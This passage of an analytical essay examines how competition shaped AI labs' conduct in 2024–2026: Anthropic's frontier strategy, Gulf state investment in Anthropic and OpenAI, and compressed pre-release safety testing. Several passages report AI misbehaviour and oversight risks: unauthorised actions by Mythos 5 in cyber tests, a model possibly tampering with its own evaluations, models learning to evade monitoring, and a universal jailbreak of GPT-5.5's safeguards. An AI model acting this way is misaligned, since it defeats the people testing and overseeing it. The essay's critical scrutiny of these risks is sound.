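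A more recent case is embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a lab with access like an employee's. Amodei proposed them in September 2026, Anthropic committed to accepting them, and the White House accord then advocated similar steps for the industry. The quick succession suggests that Anthropic had some influence, although rivals' signing a voluntary document falls far short of having evaluators work in their offices.

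Other evidence suggests that safety standards are falling. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (March 2026) described capabilities advancing while global summits shifted their focus from guardrails to commercialisation. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that all the labs "succumb to the incentives" and that Anthropic was the most striking case because it had talked the most about safety.

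*Two Anthropics* proposes comparing how quickly safety practices and capabilities spread between labs, and judges that capabilities were spreading faster as of May 2026. This comparison helps assess whether the race-to-the-top strategy is enough. It cannot show whether Anthropic has any effect, since a careful lab might slow a decline without stopping it.

According to the same essay, safety constraints would most likely cause Anthropic to lose ground to less careful developers. By the time Amodei called for a slowdown that autumn, Anthropic was ahead. Its constraints had evidently not kept it from the frontier, which supports the hope that careful labs can compete and counts against the claim that they must be less careful to keep up.

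### The five tests

Competitive necessity is a good defence of Anthropic's decision to stay near the frontier but a weak defence of leading it. Anthropic could not have studied the most capable models without building them, and it needed investors who expected returns. But in 2023 its public model was weaker than OpenAI's, and it still raised money, hired researchers and wrote the policy that its rivals' policies came to resemble.

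The most obvious alternative was the policy Gwern described, which was to do frontier research internally and release only second-best models. Anthropic has never explained in detail why this became unworkable. The likely reasons are respectable: customers pay for the best model, their payments fund the next one, and a model kept in-house now accelerates research anyway. Anthropic could also have released its best models somewhat after a rival had matched them, roughly as happened with the first Claude.

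Anthropic does worst on candour. It let an understanding about its rank among AI labs lapse without saying so, and people who had relied on that understanding found out from a product launch. It has since become more open: Amodei now says plainly that leading accelerates the field, and the company publishes figures on how much of its research Claude leads. Competition explains the limits of this openness. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions are a reasonable precaution for a lab worried about a race, but a lab protecting its lead would make them too.

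Reversing the move gets harder every year. Anthropic has promised hundreds of billions of dollars for computing power and needs the revenue to pay for it, and Amodei himself has warned that a wrong forecast could lead to bankruptcy. The company can still delay a particular model, as it did in 2026. Choosing to be a close second for several years would be harder, and none of its published commitments describes conditions under which it would do so.

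Anthropic has a better record on seeking remedies. In June 2026 it called for a verifiable pause mechanism covering labs in several countries, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Amodei has since proposed legal speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Such limits would affect Anthropic sooner than most labs because it has automated so much of its research, although a freeze would also benefit whichever lab is ahead. Tegmark criticizes what the companies did in earlier years, arguing that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. Anthropic asked for limits on pace once it was ahead, but they would have done more to spare it this concession while it was still behind.

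## Taking investment from Gulf states

Staying at the frontier requires enormous amounts of money, and in July 2025 Dario Amodei told Anthropic's employees that the company would seek some of it from the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Qatar, Gulf monarchies that invest much of their oil and gas income through state-owned sovereign wealth funds. Less than a year earlier, Amodei had written that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world. He justified the change largely by pointing to what other AI companies were already doing.

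### The Saudi refusal in 2024

Anthropic's first dealings with Gulf funds concerned FTX's stake in the company. FTX had paid $500 million for about 8% of Anthropic, and after the exchange collapsed, its administrators sold the shares to repay customers. PYMNTS's *FTX's Stake in Anthropic Draws Sovereign Wealth Fund Investors* cites a March 2024 CNBC report that sovereign funds were interested but that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi Arabia on national security grounds. The Decoder's *OpenAI rival Anthropic seeks new investors* notes that Anthropic's founders could reject a buyer but took no part in the fundraising.

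The refusal was narrower than later accounts suggest. CryptoRank reported at the time that Anthropic did not plan to object to other sovereign funds, including Abu Dhabi's Mubadala. A Mubadala company then bought the largest block of the shares for about $500 million. Hussain Sajwani, the chairman of the Dubai property developer DAMAC, bought another $50 million worth, according to Gulf News' *How a late-night call made Sajwani $3b on Anthropic*.

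Turning Saudi Arabia away also cost Anthropic nothing, because the proceeds went to FTX's creditors whoever the buyer was. The episode is therefore weak evidence of what the company would do when its own funding was at stake. In 2025, Anthropic went from not blocking an Emirati buyer to seeking Gulf investors itself. Critics who describe this as abandoning a rule against Gulf money overstate the earlier rule.

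### Amodei's memo to staff

WIRED obtained the Slack message in which Amodei explained the decision, and other outlets quoted it at length.

Amodei's main argument was about scale. *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (Kurko, 2025) reports that he put the capital available in the Middle East at "easily $100B or more" and said that without access to it, staying on the frontier would be "substantially harder". The $100 billion was what the region had to invest, and Anthropic could expect only part of it. Amodei was claiming that refusal would make Anthropic more likely to lose its place, not that it would make staying on the frontier impossible, and he gave no estimate of how much more likely.

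Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, acknowledged that the company's success would enrich "dictators", which he called "a real downside". But he thought that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*. He is right that the principle is difficult to follow, since any company that sells to the public will have some bad customers, but hardly anyone holds it. Selling a share of future profits to an authoritarian government is a separate decision about a known buyer, and a company can refuse that sale without vetting everybody who might ever gain from its work.

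The memo's most important distinction was between taking money from the Gulf and building there. Tangermann recounts in *So Much for Ethical AI* that Amodei thought it "dangerous" to hand key AI hardware to "authoritarian governments". But he considered selling Claude in the region a "pure positive" as long as Anthropic built no data centres there and enforced its usage policy.

Drawing the line at data centres makes sense because a government can seize chips on its own territory, or threaten to cut off a company that has come to depend on them, whereas a minority shareholder gets a claim on profits and can be outvoted. Those profits would do little to help the Gulf states get chips. They already had money but lacked American permission to import the best processors, and owning shares in Anthropic did not give them that.

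Amodei wanted investment that was "narrowly scoped" and "purely financial", so that no investor gained leverage. But he said the unspoken prospect of money in later rounds could still give a fund "some soft power". He also worried that the largest sums might not come without other concessions. According to The American Bazaar, he planned to take what was available without conditions and hold firm if the investors asked for more.

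Amodei also complained of a "race to the bottom" in which rival companies gained an advantage by getting closer to the region's governments. He argued that since nobody had stopped it, Anthropic was "stuck with it as an individual company" and had to recover some of the lost ground in a "less objectionable" way. Two months before the memo, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, unlike Anthropic, had accompanied President Trump on his tour of the Gulf.

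Amodei expected a "comms headache" because the media were "always looking for hypocrisy, while also being very stupid". His position is consistent, since someone can favour a rule against doing something, lose the argument, and then do it rather than be the only one to abstain. But Hobbes's exemption would cover this only while the pressure lasted, and Anthropic's circumstances soon improved greatly.

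### Who invested, and when

The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) was the first Gulf state fund to invest directly in Anthropic. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar's $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) reports that Anthropic named QIA as a "significant" investor in its September 2025 round, and that the company had previously ignored Middle Eastern sovereign wealth. Anthropic stopped selling to Chinese-controlled companies in the same month as the round.

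MGX, an Abu Dhabi AI investment firm, became more prominent in 2026. Anthropic (2026) listed it as one of five co-leaders of the February round, behind Coatue and Singapore's sovereign fund GIC, and listed QIA lower down. Abu Dhabi launched MGX with Mubadala and the Emirati technology company G42 as founding partners. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of the country's president.

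MGX invested in Anthropic again in May. Anthropic (2026) named it among the significant investors in a $65 billion round, and The National (2026), an Abu Dhabi newspaper, reported that MGX publicised its part in the deal the next day. Zawya's *Qatar's QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round* reported that QIA also invested again, although Anthropic's announcement did not name it. Varghese (2026) reports in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* that Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November and that MGX bought more in the offering.

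The valuations below, except the one for 2024, include the new money raised.

| Date | Transaction | Valuation of Anthropic | Gulf investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | FTX sells its shares | $18.4 billion | Mubadala, Sajwani |
| September 2025 | $13 billion round | $183 billion | QIA |
| February 2026 | $30 billion round | $380 billion | MGX, QIA |
| May 2026 | $65 billion round | $965 billion | MGX, QIA |
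| November 2026 | $81.3 billion stock market offering | over $1 trillion | MGX |

*Who are the seven founders worth nearly $20b each after Anthropic's IPO?* (Varghese, 2026) gives the size of the offering, and Anthropic's valuation can be calculated from Amazon's and Google's stakes. The two companies together own about 28% of Anthropic, worth more than $300 billion at the offer price of $83 a share, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*.

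Anthropic's announcements do not break the rounds down by investor, so the Gulf funds' contributions have to be estimated. An MGX spokesperson told Bloomberg that the firm had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion when the first day of trading closed at $97.17 a share. By then, a share bought in February had risen to nearly three times its purchase price, allowing for the new shares issued since. To make $20 billion on the February round alone, MGX would have needed to invest about $11 billion. That would be more than a third of a round with seven lead investors, so its contribution was almost certainly much smaller. Varghese reports that MGX already owned some Anthropic shares by February, and these cheaper shares probably account for a good part of the gain.

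Sajwani values his $50 million purchase from FTX at $3 billion, 60 times what he paid. If Mubadala has kept everything it bought in the same sale, and its shares have risen as much, they are worth about $30 billion. The sale may therefore have enriched an Emirati state fund more than any other transaction, though it brought Anthropic no money. Anthropic could have tried to block the sale in 2024, when the company was far smaller and few people would have predicted such a return.

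### OpenAI's larger bargain

OpenAI took Gulf investment sooner and went further. MGX joined its $6.6 billion round in October 2024. Three months later, MGX was one of the first backers of Stargate, the $500 billion data centre project that OpenAI announced with President Trump. MGX has since co-led a $122 billion round in OpenAI, which Varghese counts as its fifth follow-on investment in the company.

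In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to operate Stargate UAE with Oracle. G42 agreed to build the project, a one-gigawatt cluster of AI computers in Abu Dhabi. Two months later, Amodei's memo ruled out such a project for Anthropic. OpenAI presented Stargate UAE as part of a programme to help friendly countries develop AI on democratic terms, which was odd because the Emirates is a hereditary monarchy. The project's defenders argued more convincingly that the Emirates would buy advanced computing from somebody, and that American operators could impose security conditions that Chinese ones would not.

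OpenAI's need for capital also changed its structure. The company had capped investors' earnings and reserved any profit above the cap for its non-profit parent. In December 2024 it wrote that it needed more capital than it had imagined and that, at this scale, investors wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". Altman explicitly linked the change to competition in a letter to employees the following May. He wrote that the capped structure had made sense when there might be one dominant effort to build AGI, but did not "in a world of many great AGI companies".

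OpenAI could support this claim with contract terms as well as a chief executive's judgement. Investors in the October 2024 round could reportedly ask for their money back if the company did not restructure within two years, and the Japanese company SoftBank was to reduce its large commitment if the restructuring was not complete by the end of 2025. OpenAI therefore risked losing funding if it refused to restructure, although it had agreed to those terms itself.

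But the restructuring also shows how a lab can ask for more than it needs. OpenAI originally planned to end the non-profit's control of the business. After discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it announced in May 2025 that the non-profit would keep control, and investors still paid. They had needed the cap on their returns removed, but evidently didn't need the non-profit to lose control. Without the two attorneys general, OpenAI might have ended that control too and called it a necessity.

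Anthropic had no profit cap to remove because it had issued ordinary shares from the start. It relied instead on its public-benefit status and a trust with power over board appointments. It gave up less than OpenAI did for Gulf money, which supports Amodei's description of Anthropic's course as the less objectionable one. Both labs may still have conceded more than they had to.

### Did Anthropic need the money?

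The rounds grew far beyond what Anthropic had reportedly set out to raise. Press reports first put the September 2025 round at $5 billion and later at $10 billion, and it closed at $13 billion. Early reports put the February 2026 round at $10 billion, and it closed at $30 billion. On these numbers, Anthropic could have met its original targets without Gulf money unless QIA put in more than $8 billion in September or the two Gulf funds together put in more than $20 billion in February, both of which are very unlikely.

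A higher target might have been right, since costs were rising and rivals were raising more. A better check is what the company did with the money. Mowshowitz (2026) found in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the October stock market filing, that Anthropic had raised $141 billion over its lifetime and still had $131 billion.

Suppose that Gulf funds supplied a fifth of each private round from September 2025 to May 2026, which is probably generous. That comes to $21.6 billion. Anthropic could have done without all of it and still had about $109 billion in October. If the share was a third, it would have had $95 billion. The stock market offering then raised another $81.3 billion, with orders for nearly seven times the shares available, according to a Bloomberg report that Gulf News carried. (Investors often ask for more than they want in a popular offering, so real demand was lower,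 but there was clearly no shortage.)

One good reply from Anthropic's defenders is that a company can need cash it never spends, because suppliers want evidence that a customer can pay before they build for it. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that the filing listed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, and a company with commitments of that size needs a large reserve. Even so, $21.6 billion is about 5% of the leases, and it is hard to believe that a supplier willing to deal with Anthropic when it had $131 billion in cash would have refused if it had $109 billion.

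The other reply is that nobody knew any of this in July 2025. Anthropic had raised $3.5 billion that March at a valuation of $61.5 billion. It was much smaller than OpenAI, and its sales had grown too fast for a sensible planner to rely on the trend continuing. Given what Amodei knew, adding a large new group of investors was reasonable insurance against a bad year for fundraising. That is a respectable reason for taking the investment, though I would not call it necessity.

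The insurance argument weakens with later funding rounds. By February 2026 the company was expanding a planned $10 billion round to $30 billion, and MGX was co-leading the round.

No frontier lab offers a clean comparison, because MGX has also invested in Musk's xAI, and Google and Meta can pay for AI out of their other profits. The closest thing to a lab that refused Gulf money is Anthropic itself before September 2025, which had reached the frontier in four years without direct investment from a Gulf state. It also had other large investors, including GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, which led the February round. Singapore has a flawed democracy, but Amodei's objection to enriching dictators applies to it much less. Anthropic could also have made a narrower concession, such as accepting a small Gulf stake in a single round with no leading role.

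### Did the passive-investor limit hold?

American law has a workable definition of a passive stake, which is one that gives the investor no board seat or right to observe board meetings, no access to non-public technical information, and no say in important decisions about the company's technology. The government committee that reviews foreign investment can examine even a minority holding in a sensitive technology company if the investor gets any of these.

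There is no public sign that MGX or QIA has any of them. The voting structure also leaves outside shareholders little formal power, so a Gulf fund with a few per cent of the company could not outvote the founders. The founders' holding company was to have 50.1% of the votes after the offering, and even Amazon and Google hold shares that generally carry no vote, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026).

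Votes are only one source of influence, though. In *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, Rijo (2026) found from documents attached to the filing that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. That gives Google leverage over the business. A Gulf fund with a similar arrangement would no longer be a purely financial investor in Amodei's sense, whatever its voting rights.

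The ban on building in the region appears to have held as well. When Anthropic announced the May round, it listed new computing capacity from Amazon, from Google and Broadcom, and from SpaceX, all American companies. The line between owning shares and owning hardware is less clear for the investors. MGX and its partners have bought Aligned Data Centers, an American operator. MGX also has a stake in SpaceX, and in October its directors discussed SpaceX's growing income from leasing computers. Abu Dhabi therefore earns something from Anthropic's computing bills as well as from its shares in the company. None of this puts chips under Emirati jurisdiction, which the memo said to avoid.

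Soft power is much harder to check, because a company that wants to please an investor may simply never raise certain subjects. Amodei said it would arise through the hope of money in future rounds. That condition was met, since QIA invested in at least three rounds in nine months, and MGX took part in two and then the public offering. MGX's spokesperson said that buying across several rounds had kept its average price attractive. A change in Anthropic's position on something the funds care about, such as exports of advanced chips to the Gulf, would be clearer evidence of influence, but no such change is publicly known.

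The public offering is the most awkward part of the record. A company and its banks decide who receives shares in an offering, and orders were nearly seven times the supply, so Anthropic could have excluded MGX and raised the same amount. MGX would then have had to pay the market price, which closed 17% above the offering price, though a defender can call exclusion an empty gesture because MGX could have bought shares on the exchange the same day. Anthropic may have been reluctant to offend an investor that had supported it twice that year, which would be understandable but also a small case of the soft power that Amodei had predicted.

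### Hypocrisy, or the least bad choice?

Tangermann's verdict on the memo was "ethics be damned". He pointed to the UAE's record of holding prisoners of conscience and torturing immigrant workers, and saw Anthropic's decision as part of an industry-wide pattern in which companies drop their principles when they need money for infrastructure. A critic could find the decision troubling without thinking Anthropic is especially bad, because Amodei had argued that AI would be powerful enough to decide whether democracies or autocracies prevail. Someone who believes that has more reason than an ordinary executive to keep autocracies from owning part of an AI company.

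Defenders answer that the shares made little difference to the balance of power, because QIA already had $524 billion and one successful investment does not make so rich a fund a new kind of threat. They add that refusing the investment would have left Anthropic with less money than competitors who were willing to build in Abu Dhabi, without keeping the Gulf out of frontier AI, since MGX was also financing OpenAI and xAI. And because those competitors had moved first, Anthropic's decision could hardly have encouraged them to follow.

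The reply about rivals is a strong answer to the charge that Anthropic worsened the race for Gulf money, but it does less to address the worry about Anthropic's own character. The company had been the prominent lab without Gulf state funding, and it gave up that distinction for a sum it could probably have raised elsewhere. The Gulf funds also gained some respectability. When MGX announced its part in the May round, it said it was supporting Anthropic's "continued investment in safety and interpretability research", nearly repeating Anthropic's own description of what the money was for.

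Anthropic's record on candour is mixed. Inside the company, Amodei set out the drawbacks of the decision more plainly than most executives would, even in private, but the public learned his reasons from a leak. Anthropic has since named Gulf funds in its announcements without giving amounts or terms, and its stock market listing may not reveal them either. American rules require a company to identify holders of more than 5% of its voting shares. MGX's $20 billion gain is under 2% of Anthropic's market value, so its whole stake is probably below the threshold.

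Anthropic can no longer fully reverse the decision. It can stop placing shares with Gulf funds, which would be a real but modest return to its earlier practice, but it cannot make them sell the shares they own or stop them from buying more on the exchange. Anthropic never said what would lead it to stop. It had plenty of cash and an oversubscribed offering, and was unlikely to get a better opportunity.

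Amodei complained that nobody had prevented a race to the bottom. An obvious remedy would be a rule on investment by foreign governments that applies to every frontier lab. It could limit those governments' stakes or just require labs to publish the amounts and conditions. Anthropic does sometimes seek binding rules. It has campaigned for years for tighter controls on AI chip exports, which has somewhat strained its relations with Nvidia and the White House, but it has run no comparable public campaign on who may finance the labs.

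## Shortened safety testing and faster releases

In 2023 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind promised the White House that they would test their models before release, partly with outside experts. They did not say how long the tests would last, so a lab in a hurry could shorten them and still technically keep its promise.

### GPT-4o's single week

OpenAI's release of GPT-4o in May 2024 was the first big test of its new Preparedness Framework. According to a Washington Post report carried by the Sun Journal, OpenAI sent out invitations to a launch party before testing began, and testers compressed the framework's evaluations into one week to meet the launch date its leaders had set. Employees complained, and one insider said, "We basically failed at the process."

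A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, speaking anonymously, confirmed that testing took a week and admitted that the timing was "squeezed", but said it was enough to complete the tests. The team had rehearsed beforehand and had human evaluators waiting in several cities. In April, it had also agreed with the company's leaders that if the results were alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A spokesperson denied that OpenAI had cut corners and said it had held back some multimedia features for further safety work.

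The fallback is a better answer than the spokesperson's denial, because it meant that OpenAI could have kept its launch date even after a bad result. But it could help only if the tests caught the problem, and the internal group that reviews the results had also been warned to expect little time. Outside testers had longer. They worked on successive versions from early March to late June, which gave them about ten weeks before the launch, but they were still testing six weeks after it.

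None of the insiders in the report blamed a particular rival. Google opened its annual developer conference the day after the launch, so OpenAI may have chosen the date because of Google, but that is an inference. OpenAI promised to allow more time in future.

### From months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside groups to test models from months to days. The article, reproduced in Goldbach (2025), *Need Longer AI Testing Time*, draws on eight people familiar with the company's testing. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but some had less than a week with o3, which OpenAI was about to launch. The insiders attributed the shorter testing to "competitive pressures" from companies such as Google, Meta and xAI.

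One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers discovered some dangerous capabilities only two months into the work. This is the most useful detail in the article because it is evidence that longer testing can reveal dangers that shorter testing misses. However, it is one anonymous person's recollection of a model that was new to everyone, and testers have since learned where to look.

The article also questioned what OpenAI was testing. The company had committed to fine-tuning models on specialised material, such as virology data, to estimate how much they could help a determined attacker, but it had done this only in a limited way, with an older model. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* pointed out that the safety report for o3-mini included a fine-tuned result for GPT-4o but none for the newer models. OpenAI also ran some safety tests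 on near-final versions and then released slightly different ones.

OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process faster, that there was no agreed recipe for fine-tuning, and that the versions it tested were "basically identical" to the ones it launched. The point about automation is partly right, since a computer can put thousands of questions to a model overnight. But automated tests only cover dangers that people have already thought of, and people still need time to design tests for new ones.

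The contrast between months and days also makes the change look more recent than it was, because most of the fall in testing time came before the spring of 2025. METR had six days with o1-preview in September 2024 and seven with GPT-4.5 in February 2025, but at least 15 with o3, the model at the centre of the complaints.

### Two models without safety reports

Labs normally publish a system card with each new model, describing the tests they ran and what they found. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that same April without one. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and would not get a separate card (*OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*, 2025), although OpenAI said it beat some of the company's existing models, particularly at programming.

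When CyberScoop asked about this policy, OpenAI pointed to a 2023 statement that it would prioritise testing for models more powerful than the current industry frontier. It is reasonable to spend the most effort on the most capable models, but under a standard that moves with the industry, a given model needs less testing as rivals advance. This extends marginal-risk reasoning to safety documentation. GPT-4.1 would have been the most capable model in the world two years earlier, and any harm it could do in April 2025 was not reduced by the existence of stronger models from other companies.

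Google had already gone further with a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. It released the model on 25 March 2025, called it its most intelligent, and opened it to free users within days. It did not publish a model card (its name for a system card) until 16 April, and that card was only six pages long. The full technical report followed in June. Google had promised governments that it would report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks. It defended the delay by saying that the March version was experimental, that it had done its own safety testing, and that it would publish full documentation when the model became generally available.

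A preview can be a precaution if few people get it and the developer learns something from it before expanding access. But a preview open to anyone exposes the public to roughly the same dangers as a release. Google's preview label delayed the report but did not limit access, the opposite of what a preview should do.

In both cases, outsiders could not check the tests when checking would have been most useful, but neither case shows that a lab skipped them.

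### The code red

In early December 2025, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was in a "code red". He wanted them to focus on improving ChatGPT and postponed other projects, including advertising. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, 29 days after GPT-5.1. Some employees had reportedly asked for more time to improve the new model. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, said that it had been in development for many months and that the code red was not the reason for its release that week.

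OpenAI was clearly responding to a specific competitor, but it is unclear whether the company cut testing. It published safety results for GPT-5.2 on the day of its release, and no public report establishes that it dropped or shortened particular tests. The code red could well have put pressure on testers, but the public evidence concerns product priorities. Altman did delay work on advertising, which shows that he could postpone even valuable projects when he chose to.

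OpenAI also says that later versions of a model need less new safety work. Its *GPT‑5.1 Instant and GPT‑5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) describes the safeguards as largely the same as for GPT-5. That is sensible for a small update, but several small updates can add up to a large one, and a lab that compares each version only with the last may never examine the total change.

### How Anthropic cleared Claude Opus 4.6

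In its 2026 system cards, Anthropic is unusually frank about what its tests could not establish. When it released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February, its policy required stronger safeguards for any model able to do the whole job of a junior researcher who worked for the company remotely. Anthropic wrote in the system card that the model had roughly reached the scores below which it could rule this out. One task was to speed up the training of a small language model. The threshold was a fourfold speedup, and Opus 4.6 achieved a 34-fold speedup.

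Most of the automated tests were no longer informative, so Anthropic relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees. According to the system card, none of them thought the model could do the researcher's job. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and Amodei then decided that the model had not crossed the threshold. They reached the same conclusion about the next threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, though the company called that judgement "less clear" than it would like.

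The survey was weaker evidence than it seemed. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the lowest probability an employee could choose was "<50%", so an answer from someone who saw a 40% chance of the model replacing a junior researcher within three months counted as evidence that it would not. Five of the 16 employees at first chose a higher probability. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers but did not contact those whose answers implied less risk, and one of the five never directly answered the question.

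METR agreed that the risk was very low but judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show it. METR was persuaded partly because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. That evidence did not exist when Anthropic released the model on 5 February. METR finished its review on 27 April, 81 days later.

Anthropic also disclosed that staff had used Opus 4.6 to debug the systems used to evaluate it "under time pressure". A model with hidden aims could in principle have tampered with the tests. Anthropic considered this risk insignificant for Opus 4.6 but warned that teams on tight schedules might accept code they did not fully understand.

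In Anthropic's favour, crossing the research threshold would have required little more than it was already doing. The policy required a level of security that Opus 4.6 already had, plus a written case that the risks from misaligned goals were acceptably low. Anthropic had prepared a report to that standard anyway and published it five days after the release, so publishing it first would have delayed the release by less than a week.

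By September Anthropic was relying more on safeguards than on proof that a capability was absent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, says it is hard to be sure whether the model can significantly help people with basic training make known biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic assumed that it could and applied the matching protections. It concluded "with some uncertainty" that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. In June it had taken a similar approach with Fable 5, which hands risky requests to a weaker model. In Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), a company executive called this approach "deliberately more conservative" and said it would also catch some legitimate work.

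This is a good way to handle inconclusive tests, as long as the safeguards hold. It shifts the question from what the model can do to whether anyone can get around its safeguards, which also needs testing.

### Outside testing and the pace of releases

The GPT-4 figure below comes from the Financial Times. The other testing times come from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list compiled with Claude's help and spot-checked. It covers only models whose testing time was disclosed. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests frontier models, and SecureBio is a biosecurity organisation.

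| Model | Released | Outside tester | Time before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | various | 6 months |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 15 days to 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK institute | under a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
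| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because a biology test and a test of autonomous programming need different amounts of time, but they don't show a steady decline. Testing time fell sharply after GPT-4, METR's time with OpenAI's models recovered during 2025, and the testing periods disclosed since then have mostly been short again. Anthropic has been frank, but it has often given outsiders less time than OpenAI has. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because developing the necessary experiments would have taken too long.

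*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) explains that testers given three weeks or less can find obvious weaknesses but usually cannot design new methods, adapt existing ones or repeat a failed test. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that outsiders seldom get a model more than a few weeks before launch. Limited releases have the same problem. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the general public in April 2026, yet METR and Epoch AI were "severely time-constrained" in testing it, according to *Section 2*, a set of notes on its system card.

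Meanwhile, releases sped up. OpenAI took 14 months to get from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, but went from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.6 in June 2026, averaging about eight weeks per numbered version. Google took nearly eight months between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and the smaller Sonnet 5 three weeks later. Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 were out by 1 September, and Anthropic (2026) lists Sonnet 5.5 as another September release. Some of these are cheaper models that add little danger. But four weeks of outside testing would take up half of an eight-week cycle, which helps explain why testers so rarely get that long.

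Longer testing would not solve every problem. When METR examined GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave it information about incidents inside the company, which is deeper access than most testers have had. METR (2026) warned that if a later model misbehaved less, it might only have learned to evade the company's monitoring. Testers would need deep access to the company's internal systems to distinguish evasion from real improvement, and ordinary pre-release tests don't provide that access, however long they last.

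Outside testers can also lose access for reasons that have little to do with speed. Anthropic did not let the UK institute test Mythos 5.1 before its September release, although comparable American organisations got access, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic gave no public reason, and British officials feared a turn towards protectionism. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, notes that the institute had tested Mythos 5 and reported unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber evaluation, most of them by Mythos 5. Anthropic then paused some outside cyber tests to tighten its controls. That may explain the exclusion, but the unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 also made outside testing of its successor more necessary.

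### What would two more weeks have cost?

Altman's code red is the only one of these cases in which a lab's leader named a rival as the reason for urgency. Anonymous insiders cited competition in April 2025, and critics inferred a commercial motive for GPT-4o. Anthropic mentioned time pressure without saying where it came from. Google and OpenAI defended their missing reports by classifying the models differently. So the labs have hardly ever defended their testing decisions as competitively necessary. They have mostly denied making a concession, which is less candid than openly admitting one because it gives outsiders no claim about competition to check.

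The defence would be hard to sustain anyway. OpenAI reportedly expected about $12.7 billion of revenue in 2025, or $490 million every two weeks. If o3 brought in a tenth of that in its first two weeks, delaying it by two weeks would have cost about $49 million. The company had just announced a funding round of up to $40 billion, so the loss would have been far too small to threaten its place at the frontier.

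Revenue may be the wrong measure, since a lab also wants the attention that comes with having the best model. Two labs that each release a model every eight weeks might take turns in the lead, four weeks at a time. If one of them adds two weeks of testing, it leads for only two weeks in every eight. That would hurt the lab, and it is probably closer to what executives fear than lost revenue is. But the lab is never more than a few weeks behind, so it can still study frontier models and influence its rivals.

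The delay need not accumulate either. If researchers work on the next model while testers examine the finished one, every release comes only two weeks later than it otherwise would. The delay grows only if the next model has to wait for the people or computers used in testing. With six releases a year, it could then reach twelve weeks by the end of the year, and hiring more testers would be a better solution than testing less.

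The labs' own conduct is better evidence than these sums. METR spent three weeks evaluating GPT-5 before its release, and OpenAI remained at the frontier. In August 2026, OpenAI delayed its Astra model to strengthen its security (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). If a lab can take those weeks for its most important models, it needs a specific reason not to take them for others.

Two more weeks of testing could sometimes have made a large difference. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the UK institute found a universal jailbreak that got around all the model's cyber safeguards, after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed the fix, but the institute could not verify the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Since the first search took six hours,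 a second would probably have taken only days. With Opus 4.6, two more weeks would have given the institute 13 working days instead of three.

Labs also had ways to save time without testing less, such as OpenAI's fallback for GPT-4o. They could hold back a risky feature or release a model only to vetted users. They could also give outside testers early versions sooner, as long as they left time to recheck the final one. Competition might therefore explain a particular launch date, but it doesn't explain why labs had to cut safety testing to meet it.

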